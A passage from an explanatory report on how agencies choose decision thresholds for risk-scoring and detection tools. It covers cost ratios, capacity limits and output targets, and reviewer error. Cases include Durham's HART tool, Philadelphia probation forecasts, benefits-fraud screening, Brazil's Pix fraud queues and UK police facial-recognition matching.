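Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, worked with Barnes on a similar model, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It sorted arrested people into those likely to commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only a lesser offence (moderate) or none (low). A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). The force stopped using HART in September 2020, according to the local news site Aycliffe Today.

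Durham police were themselves consulted about the errors HART could make. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Sheena Urwin, then Durham's head of criminal justice, says the worst error would be to forecast low risk for someone who turned out to be high risk. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) reports that the organisation decided the cost ratios. With those ratios, in the data used to build it, HART made 2.8 false high-risk forecasts for every serious offender it failed to forecast as high risk. In a test on 14,882 custody records from 2013, the figure was 2.2.

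In that test HART put 18.5% of cases in the high-risk group, although only 11.9% led to a serious offence. The preference for avoiding misses had made the group about 50% larger than the number of serious offenders. Of about 2,750 high-risk forecasts, 931 were correct and the other two-thirds were wrong.

The builders said that HART was 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error. This means that about 98% of the people it forecast as low risk did not commit a serious offence. But 88% of all the people in the 2013 records did not commit one either, so low-risk labels assigned at random would have scored 88%. HART also missed nearly half of the serious offenders in that year's records. It put most of those it missed in the moderate group, where they counted as a less dangerous error, even though moderate risk was the category that could lead to Checkpoint instead of prosecution.

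A suspect wrongly forecast as high-risk could lose that chance. The campaign group Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* reports about 3,300 high-risk assessments between 2016 and 2021 and accuses the tool of deliberately overestimating people's likelihood of reoffending. That complaint is fair when applied to the label, because HART's output was a forecast that the person would commit a serious offence. An official, by contrast, can believe that the chance of this is one in three and still think it right to treat the person cautiously, without overestimating anything. Giving custody officers the probability, and applying the cost ratio afterwards, would have let them see how much of the forecast came from evidence and how much from caution.

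Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, advise police forces to consider what justifies a precautionary approach to misses before adopting one. According to Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, the right balance of errors for HART depends on the weight given to protecting the public and to the rights of the people whose freedom the police restrict. In both Philadelphia and Durham the agency made that judgement, though who should have the authority to make it is a separate question.

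### Who bears the errors

The expected-cost rule adds all harms together and ignores who suffers them. A probationer who has to attend extra meetings because of a false forecast gets only the same slight increase in safety as every other resident. Many people think such a sacrifice needs a better justification than a favourable total.

High thresholds also impose harm on people without their consent. The victims of a robber whom the software missed did not agree to the department's cost ratio, and flagging nobody would still leave some people harmed so that others could stay free. This supports counting everyone's losses, but agencies have little reason to count losses that fall on others. Barnes and Hyatt describe a false positive in Philadelphia as, to a degree, an unwarranted use of the agency's resources, without mentioning the probationer's time or liberty.

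Compensation would give agencies a reason to count such losses. If the authorities in Texas had been liable for the $20,000 or so that Gutierrez Lugo's employer spent on lawyers, mistaken arrests would have shown up in their budgets. Money can make up for a legal bill or a missed rent payment, but it cannot compensate someone who has died.

Singh and colleagues also try to account for distribution, using a penalty for unequal treatment that measures the largest gap between groups in the true positive rate. This would show if the software finds a smaller share of the targets in one group than in another, but not if it flags innocent members of one group far more often, which is the inequality that matters most when a flag leads to a punishment or a search.

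### Ten guilty men

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied to flagging, his ratio makes a wrong flag ten times as bad as a miss. The cost ratio is then 0.1, and a person should be flagged only if they are at least 91% likely to be a target. Even setting C's list, at 75%, falls below this threshold, so flagging nobody has the lowest cost of the policies in the running example.

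Philadelphia's leaders began with the reverse of Blackstone's ratio, treating a miss as ten times as bad as a wrong flag. They may still have agreed with Blackstone, because he was writing about criminal punishment and they were deciding how closely to supervise people whom courts had already sentenced.

Others take the maxim to mean that imprisoning or killing someone on weak evidence wrongs that person, and that no number of captured targets makes up for it. The expected-cost rule has no such limit. If an official believes that a missed bomber would kill a thousand people, the cost ratio for a lethal strike could reach 1,000, and the rule would recommend killing someone with a 99.8% chance of being innocent.

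Defenders of the rule can reply that every court convicts some innocent people and societies keep their courts open, so no legal system treats wrongful punishment as infinitely bad. But accepting some risk of wrongful punishment doesn't mean that the acceptable risk should rise without limit as officials' estimates of the danger rise, and those estimates are often the least reliable number in the calculation. A minimum probability for each severe action, fixed in advance and independent of the cost ratio, would guard against errors in those estimates. Officials could still use expected costs to decide among cases that met the minimum.

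### Small harms in large numbers

If each check takes ten minutes of an innocent person's time, the checks at setting A waste about 1,665 hours. The rule can account for this as long as someone counts the ten minutes against each wrong flag. But officials who look at one case at a time may see a trivial inconvenience on one side and a possible crime on the other, and round the inconvenience down to zero. The rule then recommends flagging everyone, because wrong flags carry no weight.

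Adding up ten-minute delays can still understate the harm. A detector that runs every month on the same habits tends to flag the same people, and a driver's fifth stop may be much worse than the first. Wrong flags can also cause misses if, as Axelsson feared, staff stop responding to alarms. Both effects are reasons for a higher threshold than a simple sum would give. An agency can detect them only if it measures the burden over a year rather than case by case.

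Some philosophers hold that no number of minor annoyances can outweigh a single death. If they are right, very low thresholds are acceptable for a check that really is minor, provided that the same people aren't checked repeatedly.

### When a correct flag prevents nothing

Flagging a target has value only if the action that follows does some good. Let e be the share of the harm that the action prevents. A flag then saves e × r units when the person is a target, and the required probability becomes

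p > 1 ÷ (1 + e × r)

If the cost ratio is 100 and the action prevents a quarter of the harm, the effective ratio is 25, and the best setting in the running example is B instead of A. If the action prevents a fiftieth of the harm, the best setting is C. If it prevents none of it, the required probability is 100%, and the agency should flag nobody even if its detector is excellent.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews evidence on crime programmes, describes a randomised trial in Philadelphia of people whom the model had newly classified as high-risk. Hyatt and Barnes assigned 447 cases to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary probation. The model had flagged both groups, so any difference between them would come from the supervision rather than the forecasts. Intensive supervision did not significantly reduce new offending. A separate trial in the city found less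 non-violent offending among people assigned to cognitive-behavioural therapy. A ten-to-one cost ratio might therefore have been defensible for assigning people to therapy but far too high for assigning them to extra meetings with a probation officer.

### Capping the false positive rate first

An agency that cannot agree on a cost ratio can instead choose the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then catch as many targets as possible without exceeding it. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that no rule within that limit catches more targets than flagging the people whose evidence has the highest likelihood ratio and continuing down the list until the limit is reached. Analyse-it's *Decision threshold*, a guide to statistical software for medical tests, says that people often choose thresholds for simple screening tests by fixing one of the two rates in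 this way.

With a cap of 0.1%, the agency in the running example would choose setting B. It would not have to say how bad a missed target is, and it could promise the public that, on average, an innocent person's chance of being flagged is no more than one in 1,000. The cap comes closer than the expected-cost rule to treating protection of the innocent as a limit, because a higher estimate of the danger would not loosen the cap.

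A list can satisfy a cap on the false positive rate and still consist mostly of innocent people. If one person in 100,000 is a target, setting B flags 6 targets and about 1,000 innocent people. Choosing B over A and C also still implies a cost ratio, which is between about 3 and 30 when one person in 1,000 is a target and between about 300 and 3,000 when one in 100,000 is. An agency can use the cap to protect innocent people, then work out the implied ratio to check whether the search is worth running.

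### A threshold for each action

An agency that can respond in several ways can give each response its own cost ratio, and so its own threshold. A benefits office might arrive at something like this:

| Action | Cost ratio | Required probability | Setting | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 100 | 1% | A | 10,890 |
| Write to ask for an explanation | 20 | 4.8% | B | 1,599 |
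| Suspend the payment | 2 | 33% | C | about 400 |

The office would catch most of the frauds that setting A catches, but about 100 innocent people, instead of 9,990, would lose their payments. A claimant's reply to the letter can also raise or lower the estimated probability of fraud before the office considers a suspension.

Strictly speaking, the office should compare each action with the next milder one rather than with doing nothing. If a letter alone would expose most frauds, suspending the payment at once prevents little additional harm, so the effective cost ratio for suspension is below 2 and the required probability is above 33%.

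Philadelphia's model had three levels of supervision for this reason. Before the model, most people on probation reported once a month whatever their record. With it, the department planned to put 55% to 60% of cases under its lightest supervision, so the forecasts increased the burden on some people and reduced it for many others.

Durham's three categories worked differently, because a moderate-risk forecast gave a suspect access to Checkpoint and a high-risk one did not. In the 2013 test, 332 of the high-risk forecasts were for people who committed no recorded offence of any kind in the next two years. The cost of a false positive in the high-risk category should therefore include the prosecution that the suspect might otherwise have avoided.

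## What happens when workload or output targets set the threshold?

Philadelphia's probation leaders wanted a cost ratio of ten to one, but they had enough staff to supervise only about 15% of cases intensively, and that limit largely determined the threshold. In many agencies, a manager similarly starts with the number of investigators available or the number of cases promised in the annual plan, then adjusts the threshold until the list of flagged people is the right length.

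A capacity limit is the largest number of cases that staff can handle. It caps the number of nominations, so it can only raise the threshold. Managers may also set an output target, which is the number of cases, leads or strikes they expect staff to produce. This target requires a minimum number of nominations, so it can only lower the threshold.

### Ceilings and floors

Suppose a benefits office uses the detector from the running example on its million claimants and has a cost ratio of 20. Setting B, which flags 1,599 people, is then the best of the three settings. The table shows what happens if the office can open only 1,000 cases, or if a minister orders it to open 5,000. The figures for those two lists are linear interpolations between the known settings.

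| Cases opened | What decides the number | Targets | Innocent people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Capacity limit | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| 1,599 | Cost ratio of 20 | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| 5,000 | Output target | 710 | 4,290 | 14% |

Because of the capacity limit, the office misses 150 fraudsters it would otherwise have investigated, but it also spares about 450 innocent people. About one in four of the next people on the list is a fraudster, so an extra investigator who could open another 100 cases would find about 25 frauds. At a cost ratio of 20, hiring that investigator is well worth it, and the office can show the figure to whoever sets its budget.

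To reach 5,000 cases, the office has to go 3,401 people past setting B. Those extra cases contain about 110 targets and 3,291 innocent people. Opening them makes sense only if missing a fraud is about 30 times as bad as investigating an innocent claimant, because 3,291 divided by 110 is about 30. The minister never stated that ratio and may never have thought about it, but the order implies it. In general, if m is the marginal precision among the extra people flagged, the implied cost ratio is at least

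(1 − m) ÷ m

Because the likeliest targets come first, the ratio would be below 30 for the first few hundred extra cases and would rise from there.

The office could truthfully say in its annual report that it had opened three times as many cases and caught 18% more fraudsters. To see the tradeoff, readers would also need to know that the number of innocent people investigated had more than quadrupled. A target for confirmed frauds is less crude than a target for opened cases, because closing a bad case quickly no longer counts as success. But a target of 710 confirmed frauds would still lead the office to set the same threshold.

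A fixed output target also becomes harsher as fraud becomes rarer. If fraud halves, so that only 500 of the million claimants are fraudsters, setting B flags about 1,300 people and the office must find another 3,700. Only about 61 of those 3,700 would be fraudsters, and the implied cost ratio rises to about 60, even though nobody has decided that fraud is now twice as serious. The threshold drops because the target stays the same while there are fewer fraudsters to find.

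### Fitting the threshold to the staff

Two papers from 2026 work out how to choose a threshold when staff are scarce, but their advice conflicts.

The method of Singh and colleagues calculates one threshold from ethical weights and another from the share of people the agency has capacity to act on, then uses the stricter of the two. They tested it on US census income data, criminal reoffending records and hospital records of patients with diabetes, with capacity to act on 25% of people. The capacity threshold was usually the stricter one. It was stricter in 32% of configurations when missed targets had a weight of 0.5, in 98% at a weight of 2, and in all of them at 3 or above. Once the weight reaches 3, raising it further doesn't change who is flagged. Raising capacity from 10% to 30% of people increased the average share of targets found from 26% to 53%.

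These results depend heavily on the weights. Without the limit, the thresholds that minimised the weighted errors would have flagged about 99% of people in each dataset, so almost any staffing limit would override them. Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness goals must give way to capacity if a system is to stay in use. They treat capacity as fixed, but in most agencies it is a budget decision.

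Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, study services that help people, such as cancer screening and student advising. A flag prompts people to ask for the service, but some flagged people don't ask, and some people ask without being flagged. If more people ask than staff can serve, places go to applicants at random.

In one example, 100 people have needs for a service spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the service has 20 places. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for a place unprompted and a 60% chance if flagged. Flagging the 10 people with the greatest need produces 15 requests and leaves five places empty. Flagging the top 20 produces exactly 20 requests, which is called capacity matching, but eight come from unflagged people with an average need of only 0.4. Flagging the top 30 produces 25 requests, so five people are turned away, but more of the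 places go to people with high need and the total need served rises from 14.0 to 14.2. Flagging the top 40 lowers the total to 14.0 again, because the extra people flagged need the service less.

The gain over capacity matching is tiny here, but Chan and colleagues found much larger losses from thresholds that ignored staffing. They used records of 85,160 hospital stays to simulate a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One physician assistant covered 200 patients and could check between 10 and 100 of them in a shift. Some fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the cases that the best threshold would have caught in time. Making up that loss with staff alone would have taken about 67% more capacity. Staffing also affected which model worked better. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with a worse overall score found 13% more cases on average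 than its rival, because it was better at ranking the patients near the top of the list. The percentages are illustrative because a clinician estimated the chances that a patient would be checked with and without an alert.

Chan and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best threshold always flags enough people to keep the staff fully occupied. Under Singh and colleagues' rule, staff can be idle when the ethical weights imply a stricter threshold than staffing does. The difference comes from what happens to someone flagged by mistake. In the sepsis model, checking a healthy patient uses up a place but does the patient no harm, so there is no benefit in leaving a place empty. A claimant investigated for fraud, or a driver pulled over for a search, is harmed even if the investigator had nothing else to do. Applying the fill-every-place rule to investigations would make capacity a minimum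 number of cases instead of a maximum. An office with capacity for 5,000 cases would open 5,000, with the same 3,291 additional innocent people as under the minister's order.

### When alerts wait in a queue

Neither paper examines what happens when nobody reads an alert in time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates that problem for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, which handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If no analyst has refused it by then, the payment goes through, and nobody can reverse it. In 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims, so most of the protection has to come before the payment settles.

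The simulation has 1.08 million accounts and gives a team of six analysts a median of six minutes per alert. Its recovery rate is close to the official rate for 2025 but below the higher rate that followed a rule change in early 2026. Around 6% of the alerts concern a transfer from a fraud victim. Under a fixed threshold, 52% of alerts expired unread when the analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day. Moving the same hours to the busiest times, with no change to the model or the number of analysts, cut this to 2%.

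With half the team, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, even with well-timed shifts. The stated threshold had not changed, but for most alerts the length of the queue determined whether an analyst saw the transfer. Zeimarani and colleagues compared this with a rule that raises the threshold as the queue grows. That rule sent fewer alerts, and only 12% expired.

| | Six analysts | Three analysts |
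|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: victims' money stopped before leaving | 57% | 24% |
| Queue-aware rule: victims' money stopped before leaving | 52% | 40% |
| Fixed rule: victims' money finally lost | 12% | 32% |
| Queue-aware rule: victims' money finally lost | 22% | 31% |

The fixed rule does better with the full team of six analysts, partly because it also blocks the highest-scoring payments without analyst review. With three analysts, the final losses are about equal. An early run suggested that the queue-aware rule would do better with four, but ten further runs did not confirm this. The simulation therefore shows that a threshold chosen for six analysts can be a bad one for three, but not that adjusting to the queue is always better. When fraud rose fivefold and the team stayed at six, every rule stopped only 9% to 16% of the victims' money from leaving.

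Automatic blocking avoids the queue, but it relies on the score being good. With the worst detector tested, the fixed rule refused about 423,000 legitimate payments. The combined harm from those refusals and the remaining fraud was nearly eight times the money victims stood to lose, so letting every payment through would have done less harm.

When an alert expires on Pix, the payment goes ahead, which favours the customer. When a benefits office suspends payments before reviewing them, a backlog instead prolongs the suspension for innocent claimants. The review times and analyst accuracy in PixSim are assumptions, since no public source gives them. PixSim also assumes that analysts are as accurate on their hundredth alert as on their first, which may not be true of real analysts.

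### Police face searches in the United Kingdom

In 2024 British police chiefs raised a facial recognition threshold to reduce false matches, then lowered it again because officers were getting too few leads. Wilding and Boffey reconstruct the episode from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

The system searches the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, and the software lists the most similar faces. An operator verifies the matches before passing them to investigators, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), which tested the software for the government, says such a search generally has two settings, the number of top matches to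 return and the similarity a photograph needs to be included. The second is a threshold in the ordinary sense, so the officer gets no names if no photograph reaches it.

In September 2024 police chiefs learned from an earlier review by the laboratory that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

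Their complaint has some merit. The software had improved since 2021, when an update led to a sevenfold increase in correct matches in Home Office tests. Some of the leads lost in 2024 must have been to real offenders, and in a murder or rape case, looking at many wrong faces to find the offender could be justified. But the number of "investigative leads" is a count of nominations, and it doesn't distinguish a lead to the offender from a lead to a stranger who resembles him.

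The council needed to know the marginal precision, the share of the extra leads that were correct. At the 2024 rate of about 250,000 searches a year, the change from 56% to 14% affects roughly 105,000 searches. If half the lost leads were correct, lowering the threshold was easy to defend for any serious crime, but if only one in 50 was correct, lowering it implied that missing an offender is at least 49 times as bad as putting an innocent person's photograph in front of an investigator. The documents give the drop in leads but not how many of the lost leads were correct.

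The errors also fell unequally. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports the laboratory's later figures for how often a search wrongly returned a match: 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. That is one search in 18 for a Black person who is not in the database, against one in 2,500 for a white person. The figures apply to particular test settings, and the Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the forces were using, so outsiders cannot combine them with the 56% and the 14%. They do show why one threshold can imply different trade-offs between wrong flags and offenders found for different groups. If the extra matches are right less often for Black suspects, the police are accepting more wrong flags of Black people for each offender they find, whatever value they place on either.

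The public and the data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias in December 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

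The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had already acted. It had bought a new algorithm that independent tests found to have no statistically significant bias, and it would test it early in 2026. Meanwhile, trained officers would review every result before anyone took further action. A government statement, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, adds that the police had reissued their training and guidance, and that ministers had asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

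The Home Office expected the replacement to be in use during 2026, but it is unclear whether forces had switched to it by the autumn. In March the regulator was still discussing the old algorithm's bias with the department, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings the inspectorate reported in November. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That share may not be measured in the same way as the earlier 56%, but it does not suggest that the strict threshold had come back.

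The same inspectorate had added to the pressure for more searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports its advice that forces should "fully exploit" the technology and close no investigation before checking the images against available databases. Such a rule may lower the base rate without lowering the threshold. Officers who once searched only when they had a clear picture and a likely repeat offender would also have to search with poor pictures and for suspects who may never have been in custody. Those suspects may not be in the database, in which case any match is wrong.

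On 4 November 2026 the government promised a law on police use of such technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a new independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The plan does not undo the 2024 decision. For now, protection against wrong matches depends mainly on the officers who look at them.

### Can reviewers repair the damage?

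A low threshold would do little harm if reviewers reliably cleared the innocent people it flagged. Their ability to do so depends first on how much time they have for each case. Three full-time investigators who each work 1,600 hours a year have 288,000 minutes between them. That allows three hours per case at setting B, 58 minutes with an output target of 5,000 cases, and 26 minutes at setting A. If the staff in all 100 posts at the German passenger unit had done nothing but review cases, they would have had about 39 minutes for each one in 2025. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that some checks of machine-nominated targets in Gaza took about 20 seconds.

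Even good reviewers can't fully offset the extra innocent people on a longer list. Suppose they keep 90% of the targets and clear 80% of the innocent people. They then pursue 540 targets and about 200 innocent people from setting B's list, compared with 639 targets and 858 innocent people from the 5,000-case list. If the shorter time per case means they clear only 60% of the innocent people on the longer list, the number of innocent people they pursue from it doubles to about 1,716.

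#### Missing what is rare

People also get worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of checking luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but the volunteers had learned to expect nothing and gave up sooner.

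Later work narrowed the finding. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people could take back an answer they had just given, and the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty button presses. But *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) found that the effect persisted in harder searches, such as those of packed-bag images, even when people could correct their mistakes.

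Professionals also miss more cases when cases are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

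Reading a benefits file is not much like glancing at a picture, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but reviewers probably still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Precision is 38% on setting B's list and 8% on setting A's, so an agency that lowers its threshold to catch more targets also makes its reviewers more likely to overlook the targets on the list. The same tendency gives innocent people some protection, since a reviewer who expects to find nothing clears most files.

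#### Ignoring the alarm

A related problem, which Axelsson feared in security staff, is alarm fatigue, where people stop responding to warnings because so many have been false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarm. Students who knew that a quarter of the alarms were real answered about a quarter of them, and ignored most of the real ones because they could not tell them from the false ones.

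Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied primary care clinicians who received on-screen reminders. Each additional reminder during a visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that the clinician accepted one. Sicker patients trigger more reminders and also leave clinicians less time, so the number of reminders may not fully explain the drop.

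#### Deferring to the machine

The opposite habit, automation bias, puts innocent people in more danger. It is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had made up. Of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the experiment, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

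Those are very large effects in people looking at the evidence themselves, and the average across many studies is smaller. *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), pooled experiments with medical decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

Reviewers can miss rare true cases by dismissing flags too easily, or defer to the detector by accepting flags too easily. Which they do probably depends on what they see most often and what their job rewards. An analyst who gets hundreds of alerts a day, nearly all false, and suffers no penalty for closing them will tend to close them. An officer who gets one plausible facial match in a stalled investigation has strong reason to believe it. An output target strengthens the tendency to accept flags, because an investigator who closes a file has to find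 another to replace it.

According to CaraComp, the British inspectors found that some officers placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches without carrying out sufficient checks, and that police did not always record their use of the system. Wilding and Boffey note that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. However, patchy records would make such arrests hard to trace, and nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake.

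#### When reviewers catch the error

Human review sometimes catches a tool's errors. The best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical error made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared what the staff did with the scores they saw and with the scores they should have seen. The tool influenced their decisions, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

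Nobody had told the staff which scores were faulty, but they could spot them because they had heard the caller's allegation, which the score did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. An operator checking a face match has much less to go on. The software has picked the faces most like the suspect's from 19 million photographs, so a wrong candidate will often look right to a person too. Studying the two pictures for longer repeats the software's test, whereas finding out that the man in the photograph was in another city that day adds evidence the software did not use.

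Such checks need not take many staff. About 215,600 of the searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match. Spending another ten minutes on each would take about 22 full-time staff across all the forces. Spending an hour on each would take about 135, which is still a small number for a national police service, though searches that return a long list of faces would need more time.

Reviewers must also be free to reject recommendations. The Allegheny staff could do so, persuading a supervisor where necessary. An investigator who is 300 cases short of an annual target has the same formal power but a strong reason not to use it. That reason mostly goes away if the agency counts properly clearing a person as a completed case, equal to confirming a fraud.

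## How can anyone know the base rate and the error rates?

The running example assumed 1,000 targets among a million people, but no real agency knows at the start how many targets there are. A benefits office using setting B would flag 1,599 claimants, investigate them, and prove that 600 had committed fraud. It would not know about the 400 fraudsters who scored below the threshold, because nobody would have investigated them.

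### Outcomes exist only for people someone checked

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least the 1980s. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test that shows whether a cheaper test was right.

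The 600 frauds the office found could come from populations with very different base rates. If it missed nobody, the base rate is 0.06% and the true positive rate is 100%. If it missed 9,400 fraudsters, the base rate is 1% and the true positive rate is 6%. Precision is 38% in both cases, because it depends only on the people the office investigated. The false positive rate is also about 0.1% in both, because nearly everyone is innocent. An agency that investigates every flag properly can therefore learn how often it is wrong about the people it flags, but not how many targets it misses.

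This makes it easier to justify raising a threshold than lowering one. If few of the people just above the cut-off turn out to be fraudsters, the office can see that it has gone too far down the list. It has to extrapolate for people below the cut-off, and the extrapolation gets less reliable further down the list.

Statistical methods can estimate the missing outcomes only by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains point estimates by assuming that everyone had some chance of selection, and that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics. A strict threshold violates the first assumption because people below it are never selected. Experts can also violate it if they never select certain people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018)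 points out that these people never enter the data, so a model can only extrapolate to them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) instead assumes a limit on how much selected and unselected people can differ, which gives a range of answers. The range shows more of the uncertainty than a point estimate does, but someone still has to choose the limit.

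### When the confirmation is weak

The 600 proven frauds may not all be frauds either. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, and conducts nearly all these audits by post. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that between 25% and 36% of the audits chosen by the main automated selection system ended because the taxpayer did not reply. In those cases, if the IRS has not yet paid the refund, it withholds the money and records a "change", just as it does when it proves an error.

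Suppose that, out of 100 such audits, 10 clear the taxpayer, 60 establish an error and 30 get no reply. The official figures would count 90% of the audits as justified, but the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. IRS officials told GAO that past research did not suggest many of the taxpayers who didn't reply were entitled to the credit, so the true share may be near the top of that range. But the IRS also uses past results to plan new audits, and a type of return whose filers seldom reply will look like a good place to find errors. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. GAO advised the IRS to calculate the success rate both with and without the audits that got no reply.

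Police confirmations can also be weak evidence. An operator may only recheck the same two photographs, or an investigator may have a quota to fill. If the Border Patrol counted arrests as successes, it would include the arrest of Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, whom prosecutors never charged.

### Nine out of ten known targets

Before launch, an agency can test a detector on known targets, but there may be very few of them. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that searched phone records for terrorist couriers, had seven. Suppose the benefits office knows of ten proven fraudsters, and its detector flags nine of them.

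If a detector catches nine of ten known fraudsters in a test, its estimated true positive rate is 90%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 55.5% to 99.7%. The interval is this wide because a detector that catches only 55% of fraudsters overall would still catch at least nine out of ten in about 2% of such tests. If the office has 1,000 fraudsters among its claimants, it might miss anywhere from 3 to 445 of them. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side of the estimate would take nearly 400 known fraudsters.

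The test on honest claimants matters more for precision. Suppose the detector flags none of 1,000 honest claimants. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.3% would do the same about one time in 20. Among 999,000 honest claimants, that rate produces about 3,000 wrong flags. Even if the detector also finds 900 fraudsters, its precision is only 23%. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, the rate at setting C, the office would have to test about 30,000 honest claimants without a false alarm.

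These calculations assume that the known fraudsters are a random sample of all fraudsters. That is unlikely, because the known ones are those the old methods could catch, and more careful fraudsters may look quite different. The estimates are even less reliable when a detector is tested on the cases used to build it, which is why Philadelphia's probation model looked much better on those cases than on cases from another year.

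### How searches shape the next round of scores

Retraining a detector on its own results can make a poor first estimate worse. Investigators search where the detector flags, find offences there partly because that is where they are looking, and record them. The builders then retrain the detector on those records, so similar people or places score higher and attract more searches. Where nobody searches, there are no new records, and the detector counts that as an absence of offences.

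Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using the published algorithm of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. The algorithm assumes that crimes resemble earthquakes, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same area. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that they ran it on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California, in 2010. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

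The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added to its data the crimes that officers would discover on those patrols, the algorithm kept sending police back to the same places, and its forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland simulation did not use any predictions the company had actually made. PredPol's founders later reported that people of colour in Los Angeles made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests that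 the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have relied on the same skewed records. The simulation is good evidence that the feedback can happen, but only weak evidence of how often it has happened.

#### The urn model

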